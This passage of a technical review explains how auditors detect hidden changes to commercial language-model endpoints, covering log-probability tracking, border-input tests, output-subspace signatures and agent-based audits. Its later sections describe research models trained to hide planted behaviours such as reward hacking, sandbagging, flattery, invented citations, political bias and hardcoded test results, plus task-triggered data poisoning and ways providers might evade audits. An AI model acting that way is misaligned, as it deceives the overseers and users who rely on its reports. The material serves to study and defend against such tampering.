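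A real adapter may therefore be easier to detect than those in TinyChange. A company that wants to change its model's behaviour will probably train on more examples or at a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further. Zhu and colleagues' rank test detected LoRA adapters from text alone after about 16 updates, in an experiment where the fine-tuning was meant to have a visible effect.

### Four months of hourly queries

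Chauvin and colleagues also ran log-probability tracking on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending one request an hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none.

In the field trial, the researchers used a much stricter threshold than in the benchmark. They compared each 24 hours of responses with the next 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The 37 changes are therefore large, and the trial would almost certainly have missed a fine-tune of one or two updates. The laboratory results show what the method can detect under controlled conditions,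 but the field trial did not look for changes that small.

No provider explained any of the changes. The researchers wrote to four of them about early detections. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The data sometimes indicated a likely cause. On one endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in the tokenizer (the software that converts text to tokens and back) rather than in the weights.

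### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints return no log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) for these endpoints and presented it at ICML 2026. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by a gap g, the model chooses the first with probability

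p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

Suppose the two tokens are tied, so that p is 50%, and a small fine-tune then widens the gap from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises to 50.25%, and an auditor would need more than 300,000 answers to detect the shift reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises to 73%. At 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce each token about half the time now nearly always produces the same one.

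A low temperature helps only if the top two tokens are tied. If their logits differed by 0.1 before the fine-tune, then at a temperature of 0.01 the same fine-tune raises p from 99.995% to 99.998%, and the auditor almost always sees the same token before and after.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that, for small changes to the weights, the power of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. With two tokens, the ratio simplifies to

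SNR² = p(1 − p) c² / T²

where c is how fast the gap changes as the weights move. At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. With any gap at all, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−g/T), which falls faster than T² does, and the ratio goes to zero. The researchers call this sharp split a phase transition. The result doesn't depend on the particular weights, so an auditor can use it without access to them.

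The computer rounds the scores to a limited number of digits, and small errors in its arithmetic can tip a near tie either way from one request to the next. An auditor can therefore find border inputs at a temperature of zero, even though exact ties would almost never happen if the scores were true real numbers. The same noise makes log-probabilities harder to compare.

### Finding ties and checking whether they persist

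The auditor searches a long list of one-token prompts by sending each up to three times at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows. She keeps any prompt that produces more than one answer.

Trying each prompt three times takes the fewest requests to find a border input, unless border inputs are extremely common. If two tokens are equally likely, three tries give the same token 1/4 of the time, so the auditor misses a quarter of border inputs, compared with half for two tries. If one prompt in 100 is a border input, she needs an average of about 400 requests to find one with either two or three tries, but about 456 with four. Three tries always takes slightly fewer requests than two, and four takes fewer than three only when more than 75% of prompts are border inputs.

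She then sends each border input 50 more times and records the set of tokens it produces, called the support. To check for a change later, she sends the same input a few more times and compares the new set with the original. In the basic version of the test, any token that appears in only one set counts as a change.

This test has two possible errors. If k tokens are tied and the model has not changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

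k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

where n₁ is the number of reference answers and n₂ the number of later ones. With two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and three later ones, this is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰ + 2 × (1/2)³. The first term is negligible and the second is 0.25. One time in four, three answers from an unchanged model will all be the same token, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the other has disappeared.

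Missed changes are much rarer than false alarms, at least if the fine-tune breaks the tie completely. The auditor would miss such a change only if all 50 reference answers contained the surviving token, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The test raises far too many false alarms, but using eight later answers instead of three would reduce the false-alarm rate to below 1%.

Chauvin and colleagues used several prompts instead. Raising an alarm whenever any of five prompts showed a mismatch would increase false alarms, because an unchanged model would trigger it 76% of the time. They therefore measured the mismatch on each prompt by total variation distance and averaged the results. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answer frequencies in the reference and later samples. If the reference answers split evenly between two options, three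 identical later answers give a distance of 0.5, while a two-to-one split gives about 0.17.

If a fine-tune breaks all five ties, the average distance is 0.5. An unchanged model reaches that value only if each of the five prompts gives three identical answers, which has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. A small fine-tune may not break a tie completely, so the auditor might lower the threshold so that four of the five are enough, which raises the false-positive rate to 1.6%. If a fine-tune moves each prompt from 50% to 90% for one token, the stricter rule detects it 21% of the time and the looser one 59%.

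These figures assume that an unchanged model splits its answers evenly between two tokens. Real border inputs can be lopsided, since arithmetic errors may tip a near tie one way more often than the other. If an unchanged model chooses one token 80% of the time, three answers will be identical 52% of the time instead of 25%. Lopsided prompts make the method less reliable, but the distance partly allows for them. Three copies of the more common token differ less from the reference frequencies than they would with an even split.

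### How well border inputs work

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models. They searched 20,000 prompts per model and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs for each. With five prompts and three answers to each, B3IT reached a ROC AUC of 0.9, and hourly tests cost $2.2 a year. The best version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same cost, and 0.88 only at $67 a year.

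Spreading the queries over more prompts was better than repeating one. Five prompts with ten answers each did better than one prompt with 50.

B3IT still detected full fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87 after a single update. That result shouldn't be applied to adapters, since one LoRA update moved the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B about 3,000 times less than one full fine-tuning update did. The paper plots its LoRA results but doesn't give the numbers.

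To check whether commercial endpoints have border inputs at all, the researchers searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts each, and on 76% with 2,000. Including endpoints that produce reasoning before they answer brought the share to 78%. The search covered only endpoints with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so it left out many of the most expensive models.

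Border inputs also depend on the provider. In an earlier search, the researchers found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint but none in nearly 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock. An auditor has to search each endpoint separately, although a border input at one provider is somewhat more likely to work at another that serves the same model. Finding border inputs and recording the reference answers cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

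In a separate trial, the researchers tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. Random variation in sampling is unlikely to explain these changes, because it would have to recur day after day.

One of the eight had a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many weights. The company's documentation lists the redirect and describes the two models as having the same lineage. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin calls the new model entirely different and points out that a customer who hadn't read the announcement would not have known about the switch. Two more of the eight involved DeepSeek-V3-0324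 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two providers may have done something similar but have no direct evidence.

The confirmed case shows that the method can detect a replaced model. It provides little evidence about whether the method can detect small fine-tunes, because Ministral is a different model with different weights throughout. Neither field trial produced a confirmed example of hidden fine-tuning, so the evidence that these methods can detect it comes from laboratory tests.

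### Hardware, faults and other causes of an alarm

Both methods need a baseline from before the change. Border inputs depend especially on the old model, because the auditor has to find them while it is still running. After an announced update, she has to start again with a new baseline, which includes anything else the company changed at the same time.

Changes in hardware can also trigger an alarm. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS paper, reports that batch size, the number of chips and the chip version can all significantly change a model's answers. They do so through the same small arithmetic differences that produce near ties, so a provider that moves an unchanged model to newer chips may break several of an auditor's border inputs at once.

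Software faults can have larger effects, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem much worse. By then Anthropic had introduced two more faults. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The other came from a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes omitted the most likely one.

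None of these faults came from fine-tuning, yet each could have changed the first token of an answer. They also lasted long enough to be mistaken for deliberate changes. Anthropic did not deploy a fix for the routing error until 4 September, so an auditor who waited for a second alarm an hour later could not have ruled it out. Two auditors could also have reached opposite conclusions. The company's routing tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so one auditor might have kept reaching a faulty server while the other never did.

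Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake later in its answer. A later recovery can't change the result of a test that checks only the first token, so such a test might have detected the problems sooner.

Chauvin and colleagues found that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures very close to it, perhaps because the software has special rules for zero. Anthropic, for example, added such a rule in December 2024 after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at zero. An auditor who tests only at zero may therefore detect a change to the special rule that doesn't affect customers who use other temperatures.

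A provider could easily recognize repeated requests for a single token after the letter "x" and hide a fine-tune by answering them from the old model or from stored responses. Auditors could use longer, more varied prompts, but these would cost more. Providers can also block short tests unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter, but not for those made through its own interface.

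Access to the newest models is more limited, so neither method can be used on GPT-6 Astra, and border inputs cannot be used on Claude Opus 5 in the form that Chauvin and colleagues tested.

Where the methods do work, an alarm shows the auditor when the endpoint changed but not why. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest running their tests continuously and starting a more expensive investigation only when one of them detects a change.

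## Telling a changed prompt from a changed model by its token probabilities

Log-probability tracking compares a few likely tokens and shows only that something has changed. Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary can help identify the cause. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that they contain information about the model's last weight matrix, which no hidden prompt can alter. An auditor who collects enough of these log-probabilities may therefore be able to tell whether a company changed its model's instructions or its weights.

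### Why a model's outputs lie in a subspace

A language model computes its next-token scores, or logits, in two stages. First, all the layers before the last turn the input, including any system prompt and retrieved passages, into a list of d numbers called the embedding, h. (This is internal to the model, unlike the embeddings stored in a vector database.) The last layer then multiplies h by an output matrix W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

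ℓ = Wh

The vocabulary size v is usually much larger than the embedding dimension d. If v = 100,000 and d = 4,096, every possible logit vector ℓ is a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of W, so all the model's outputs lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

A model might have three tokens, "yes", "perhaps" and "no", and an embedding of one number, h. If W is the column (2, 1, −3), the logits are (2h, h, −3h), which lie on the same line in three-dimensional space for every value of h.

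Endpoints return log-probabilities instead of logits, but this matters little because a log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token, which leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged. In this model, the gap between "yes" and "perhaps" is h and the gap between "perhaps" and "no" is 4h, so their ratio is 1 to 4 for any input.

| State of the model | h | Log-probabilities of "yes", "perhaps", "no" | Ratio of gaps |
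|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.32, −1.32, −5.32 | 1 to 4 |
| New hidden prompt | 0.5 | −0.52, −1.02, −3.02 | 1 to 4 |
| W fine-tuned to (2, 1.4, −3.4) | 1 | −0.44, −1.04, −5.84 | 1 to 8 |

A hidden prompt is extra input, so it changes the hidden state h and moves the output along the same line, while fine-tuning that changes the output matrix W tilts the line.

For a real model, the auditor collects d linearly independent outputs, which span the subspace. She then uses least squares to find the weighted sum of these outputs that is closest to a new output. If the difference is close to zero, the new output lies in the old subspace. She doesn't need to know the hidden prompt or repeat her earlier questions, because the subspace is the same for every input.

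### Four observations and their interpretations

From this, Finlayson and colleagues drew up a table of what an auditor might see and what it would mean.

| Observation | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
| Different logits, same subspace | Changed hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of part of the model |
| Subspace differs in only a few dimensions | LoRA update |
| Subspace differs | Full fine-tuning |

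Their evidence came from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout training. They took one output from a 70-million-weight Pythia model at training step 120,000 and measured its distance from the subspaces of other checkpoints and similar models. The output fitted only the checkpoint that produced it, and not those immediately before and after.

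This supports the last row, since ordinary training changes all the weights. The algebraic argument for the claim about hidden prompts is firm enough, because W doesn't depend on the input. No experiment tested the claim in the LoRA row.

### Collecting the subspace from a commercial endpoint

An endpoint that returns log-probabilities for only the top five of 100,000 tokens can still reveal others if it lets users change the logits. In 2024, OpenAI's endpoints had a setting called logit bias, which let customers add a number β to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to block an unwanted word. An auditor could use it to push unlikely tokens into the top five.

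She first notes the log-probability of the likeliest token, which serves as a reference. She then adds β to some other tokens and reads the new values, p′:

log p_i = log p_ref + (log p′_i − log p′_ref) − β

Suppose the reference token's log-probability starts at −0.3. After the auditor adds 20 to a rare token's logit, the endpoint returns log-probabilities of about 0 for the rare token and −8 for the reference token. The rare token's original log-probability was therefore −0.3 + 8 − 20 = −12.3.

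Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of recovering the output subspace of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100,000 tokens and an embedding size of 4,096. The cheapest version biases five tokens per call. It takes 20,000 calls to recover each full output and costs $410 for the whole subspace, but rounding errors make it unreliable. Reserving one of the five places for the reference token fixes this and raises the cost to $512.

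OpenAI's endpoint also gave slightly different values for identical requests, as if they were being handled by different copies of the model. The auditor can tell the copies apart by leaving two tokens unbiased and using the difference between their values as a label. With four copies, finding a subspace would cost $2,724. Once the auditor has the subspace, later checks are far cheaper because the first 4,096 values of a new output determine the rest.

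In February 2024, the researchers collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo to find its embedding size. They counted the directions in which the outputs varied by more than rounding error. This count matched the known size exactly on Pythia models and was between 4,600 and 4,650 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo's true size was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only add dimensions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues independently discovered much the same method. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they extracted the output matrices of two older OpenAI models, up to symmetries, for under $20.

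### Where the adapter sits

The LoRA row of the table assumes that the company put its adapter on the output matrix. In that case the new logits are

(W + BA)h = Wh + B(Ah)

The first term lies in the old subspace. The second is a weighted sum of the r columns of B, so the adapter can add at most r new dimensions. Full fine-tuning can add up to d. Finlayson and colleagues suggested looking for this kind of low-rank difference between outputs before and after an update, but left an efficient algorithm to future work.

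Many adapters do not change the output matrix W. Those in the TinyChange benchmark, for example, modified only the attention layers, which come before it. Like a new prompt, such an adapter changes h but not W. In the three-token model, a hidden instruction and an attention adapter could both move h from 1 to 0.5, giving identical log-probabilities.

Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, tested both placements a few months later. They wanted to help developers recognize stolen copies of their models, so they assumed that the investigator has W. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma, which has an embedding size of 2,048, with adapters of rank 16, 32 and 64 on either the attention layers or the output matrix. They trained on instructions in some runs and dialogue summaries in others. For 300 outputs from each version, they measured the distance from the original subspace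 and counted how many dimensions the outputs added to it.

| Model | Average distance from Gemma's subspace | Dimensions added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Adapter on attention layers | 0.00007 to 0.00011 | 1 |
| Adapter on output matrix | 670,000 to 760,000 | 11 to 22 |
| A retrained version of Gemma | 550,000 | 300 |

The single added dimension in the first two rows is an artefact of converting probabilities back to logits. By this measure, the attention adapters were indistinguishable from no fine-tuning, even at rank 64.

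Distance alone would not have identified the output-matrix adapters either, since their outputs lay further from the original subspace than the retrained model's did. The number of added dimensions clearly separated the adapters from the retrained model. This number was well below the rank of the larger adapters, with the rank-64 ones adding only 11 and 22 dimensions. Yang and Wu take this as a sign that fine-tuning used only a few directions. An auditor can therefore treat the number of added dimensions as a minimum for the adapter's rank.

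Counting so few dimensions would be harder on a commercial endpoint. If GPT-3.5 Turbo's embedding size was 4,096, faulty outputs added more than 500 dimensions to the count, about 25 times as many as any of these adapters added. An auditor would have to remove nearly all of that error to detect a LoRA update.

### What the auditor can conclude

The second row of the table also applies to changes not named in its label. Adding a document store changes h but not W, because retrieved passages are part of the input. Full fine-tuning of every layer except the last does the same. If the bank's chatbot starts recommending the bank's own savings account and its outputs stay in the old subspace, the test cannot distinguish between a new instruction, a connected folder of brochures and an attention adapter trained on sales conversations.

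An output outside the old subspace is more informative, because neither a prompt nor a document can put it there. But fine-tuning is only one possible cause. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that lowering the precision of the weights completely changed a related signature, which also depends on W. Quantizing the output matrix to save money could therefore produce the result in the row for full fine-tuning. A watermark that adjusts the logits after the last layer would probably move outputs out of the subspace too, without changing the weights. If the number of dimensions changes sharply, the provider has most likely switched to a model of a different size.

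Even the first row needs a caveat, because an auditor who sends one-token prompts could find the same logits and the same subspace even if the document store has gained material on a subject she never asks about.

If the model is open-weight, a tester can use its output matrix W to solve for the final embedding h from the endpoint's token probabilities, then compare h with the embeddings that her own copy produces under various candidate prompts. A candidate that reproduces the endpoint's embeddings on many different questions is a good explanation for the change. If none does, she has learned little, since the real prompt may not be on her list. For a closed model, she could instead try to reconstruct the prompt's text from the answers.

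The subspace also helps to identify an open-weight model that a provider is passing off as its own. A system prompt can make a model give a false name, as Cai and colleagues found, but it cannot move the model's outputs into another model's subspace. A match is strong evidence that the provider is using the open-weight model, but a mismatch doesn't rule that out, because the provider may have fine-tuned the model slightly to avoid recognition.

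### Which endpoints still allow the test

The method needs both logit bias and log-probabilities. Logit bias alone would be enough in theory, because an auditor can raise a token's bias until it becomes the most likely token and infer its logit from the amount required. But this takes about 800,000 calls per output, and finding a subspace this way would cost $16,384 at Finlayson and colleagues' 2024 prices. They knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias.

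Access to log-probabilities has shrunk since then. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning is switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the test won't work on them. It can be switched off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so an auditor may still be able to get log-probabilities from those models. The guide doesn't mention logit bias, so she would have to try it on each model.

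One developer who tested the preceding generation reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that GPT-5.1 returned up to five log-probabilities per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for more than one. A single value can be enough if the endpoint accepts logit bias, since Yang and Wu give a formula that recovers a token's original probability from its biased one. They warn that the formula can be numerically unstable because it subtracts two very large, nearly equal numbers.

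Endpoints for open-weight models are the most promising targets. Many of the 164 OpenRouter endpoints that gave Chauvin and colleagues log-probabilities served such models, and the auditor already has their W, so she doesn't need to pay for a baseline. If the embedding size is 4,096, she needs slightly more than 4,096 values from one output. An endpoint that returns 20 at a time and accepts logit bias could supply them in a little over 200 calls.

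### Signatures that are harder to fake

A provider that knows about the test can cheat by working out the subspace of the model it claims to serve and adjusting its own outputs to lie there. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) made such adjustments in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* and showed that a second geometric property still revealed the true source.

That property comes from normalization, which the three-token example left out. This step comes just before the output matrix and rescales the model's internal vector to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. The model then applies a learned scale and shift and multiplies by W, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. With a two-dimensional embedding, for instance, the outputs would lie on an ellipse in a plane, and a forger who found the right plane could still produce outputs that are not on the ellipse.

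In a test on outputs from four open-weight models, including Olmo 2 7B, and from Olmo's second-to-last checkpoint, the outputs were always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The ellipsoid adds less to the detection of hidden changes than this accuracy suggests. It can reveal a change to the learned scale and shift even when the subspace stays the same, but outputs stay on the same ellipsoid when the change is a new prompt or an attention adapter.

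It is also impractical for an outsider to find the ellipsoid of a large closed model. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the embedding size, and Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost over $150,000. Fitting an ellipsoid to the outputs of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, by their rough extrapolation. They suggest that the law could instead require providers to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party, who could then check whether a disputed output came from a particular model.

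The method in the 2026 paper on token rankings needs only the order of the tokens, not their probabilities. In the three-token model, a positive h always gives the order "yes", "perhaps", "no", and a negative h reverses it. The other four orders are impossible, so seeing one of them would prove that W had changed. Real models can likewise produce only a tiny fraction of all orders, and an auditor who has W can check whether an observed order is one of them.

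The check can detect very small changes to a model's weights. Finlayson and colleagues trained a Pythia model for a single step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, and then tested 100 complete rankings from the original model. The updated model could not have produced any of them.

Shorter rankings carry less information. The researchers needed the order of the top 2,481 tokens to tell Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version, but the endpoints in Chauvin and colleagues' survey returned at most 20. If an endpoint lets customers ban tokens, an auditor can build a longer ranking by repeatedly recording the top-ranked token and banning it, which would take about 2,500 requests for Olmo.

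## Searching for behaviour that fine-tuning put in

An auditor may have good reason to suspect a fine-tune, perhaps because an endpoint's outputs left the old subspace, without knowing what the fine-tune was for. To learn what it makes the model do, she has to find prompts that elicit the behaviour and then recognize it in the answers.

How hard it is to find a behaviour that fine-tuning put in depends mostly on how often it appears. If it appears in half of all conversations, an auditor will see it almost at once. If it appears on one prompt in 1,000, then 100 random prompts have only a 10% chance of including one that triggers it, and the auditor needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. She might overlook it even then, because one odd answer among 3,000 looks like an ordinary mistake.

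To study the search, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and hand the model to someone who doesn't know what they planted.

### The auditing game of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then trained it further to conceal that objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores, in ways the developers didn't intend, from the system that grades a model's answers. Teams of human investigators who knew nothing of this training then examined the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

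The teams had different kinds of access. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), methods that examine the model's internal computations could recover the objective, but directly asking the model about it never succeeded under realistic conditions. In a later game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the hidden behaviour was deliberate underperformance on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was also not enough to identify the underperforming models.

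Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which put a model's internal activity into a form people can read. In one example, the agent used such a tool and came to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Researchers can repeat an audit with an agent as often as they like, but the agent needs more than a few models to practise on.

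### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench supplies those models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictitious company's model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

Some of the behaviours appear in almost any conversation. One version of PRISM-4 flatters every user, and another tries to make users emotionally attached to it. Others appear only with certain subjects or users. One version invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

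The researchers trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, both using a LoRA adapter of rank 64. The first method trains the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones that keep the model normal elsewhere. The second trains it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 supposedly displayed the behaviour. The model then behaves as the documents describe, although the training included no demonstrations.

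Many of the resulting models described their hidden behaviour when asked, which would have made the benchmark too easy. The researchers therefore collected these confessions with automated questioning and had another model rewrite them to remove the admission. They trained half the models on only the rewritten answers, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO suppressed confessions more strongly. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of adding them and two ways of concealing them gives 56 models, all of which still display their behaviour more than the unmodified Llama does.

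The training also introduced an unintended behaviour. In the first version of the benchmark, many KTO models finished an answer and then wrote an imaginary reply from the user. The researchers noticed this while scanning 11,060 transcripts and traced it to a bug in the training data. In an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs, the text the model was supposed to imitate was a user's message. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. An auditor of a real endpoint could easily find an accidental behaviour like this and mistake it for the purpose of the fine-tune.

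### What the investigating agent found

The investigator is an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can write system prompts for the model under test and hold long conversations with it. After the investigator has written 25,000 tokens of its own, it must give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checks whether any of them is right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each of the 56 models, first with chat alone and then with one extra tool at a time.

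Three of the extra tools change how the agent samples text. Prefilling supplies the first words of an answer and makes the model continue from there. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Each tool has a plain version, in which the agent writes every input itself, and a scaffolded version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the tool returns all the results.

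| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, plain | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last row is one of five white-box tools, none of which did as well as the three scaffolded tools. The other four were a second kind of steering, which pushes activations towards those seen when a model confesses; sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often name; the logit lens, which reads a prediction from a middle layer; and activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words.

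User sampling, a black-box tool that has the model write users' messages, can reveal a behaviour without the agent having to guess the right prompt. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered that a model favoured Anthropic researchers, because the agent had no reason to claim to be one. In the sampled messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in the training data had. The agent then tested how the model treated employees of different companies. With scaffolded user sampling, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on transcripts. Supervised fine-tuning had taught both models to conceal the behaviour. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it.

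The averages conceal large differences between kinds of training. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents, probably because continuing raw text is so close to their training. On models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and most lowered it. An auditor doesn't know how a company trained its model, so the 58% could be far too high for the model she is testing.

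Some tools failed even though they produced useful evidence. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. One version of PRISM-4 cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. For this model, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model cheated.

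The benchmark is also easier than a real audit. The agent knows that each model has a planted behaviour, and it succeeds if one guess in ten is right. In an audit of the bank's chatbot, a list of ten suspicions, most of them false, would be of little use. AuditBench also has no clean models, so it measures how often the agent finds a planted behaviour but not its false-positive rate.

Results also depend on the auditor's access. Sheshadri and colleagues count prefilling, user sampling and text completion as black-box tools because they use only text, but an endpoint that accepts only ordinary chat messages may allow none of them. An auditor using such an endpoint can expect a result close to the 35.5%. The bank's customers have even less access because they cannot change the system prompt.

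### Looking for the task that changed most

If the auditor can also query the model as it was before fine-tuning, she can choose her prompts better by looking for subjects on which the two versions differ. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) applies this idea to one kind of tampering, in which an attacker slips a few examples into the fine-tuning data so that the model inserts chosen content when it performs a particular task. For example, it might mention Guatemala in nearly every poem. The task itself triggers the behaviour, without any secret phrase, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the content.

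The method has two stages. The first needs a list of candidate tasks, for which Sun and colleagues used 141 writing tasks with up to 30 prompts each. For every prompt, the original model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens. The auditor then gives both models the same prompt and continuation and compares their probabilities for the next token at each position. She measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

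D = ½ Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / m_i), with m_i = (p_i + q_i) / 2

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models give to token i. D ranges from 0, when the models agree, to ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a poem so far ends "across the lake there flew a", and the original model gives "bird" 90% and "kite" 10%, while the fine-tuned model gives each 50%. The midpoints are 70% and 30%, and D is about 0.10. A task's score is the average of D over all its positions and prompts, and the three highest-scoring tasks go on to the second stage.

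A high score doesn't indicate tampering, because honest fine-tuning changes predictions too. In the second stage, the auditor therefore collects 90 full answers from each model on each shortlisted task. She looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's, and reports tampering if such a string appears in at least 60% of the answers. In one of the researchers' models, "Guatemala" appeared in 87% of the poems.

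The first stage of Sun and colleagues' method requires token probabilities from both models, so the method is grey-box in the usual sense, although they call it black-box. Probabilities for the five most likely tokens are enough. The tampered task ranked in the top three for 76 of 108 models with only those probabilities, and for 73 with the full distributions. The endpoint must also let the auditor supply the beginning of an answer. The second stage uses only text, so an auditor who already suspects a particular task can skip the first.

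The 108 models are versions of Llama-3.1 8B with LoRA adapters, each trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 tampered ones. The full method named the correct task for 56 models and the wrong task for one. The remaining misses are less concerning because the tampering barely worked in about half the models. The method named the correct task for 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. It also named the correct task for 61 of 108 versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

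The method falsely flagged only one of 30 clean models, a Qwen model that tended to write "make sure" when summarizing dialogues. This low rate depended on the shortlist of tasks from the first stage. When the researchers skipped that stage and searched the answers on all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the correct task for only 16 of the 108 tampered ones. With so many tasks to search, most clean models had a harmless phrase that passed the threshold on at least one.

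The method fails when the planted content is something the original model would write anyway. One attack put "Birds" into 92% of a model's poems and went undetected, because the original model also writes poems about birds. An attacker who rotated among five names for the same thing also avoided detection, because no single name reached the 60% threshold. The method's largest weakness is that it needs the tampered task to be on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean.

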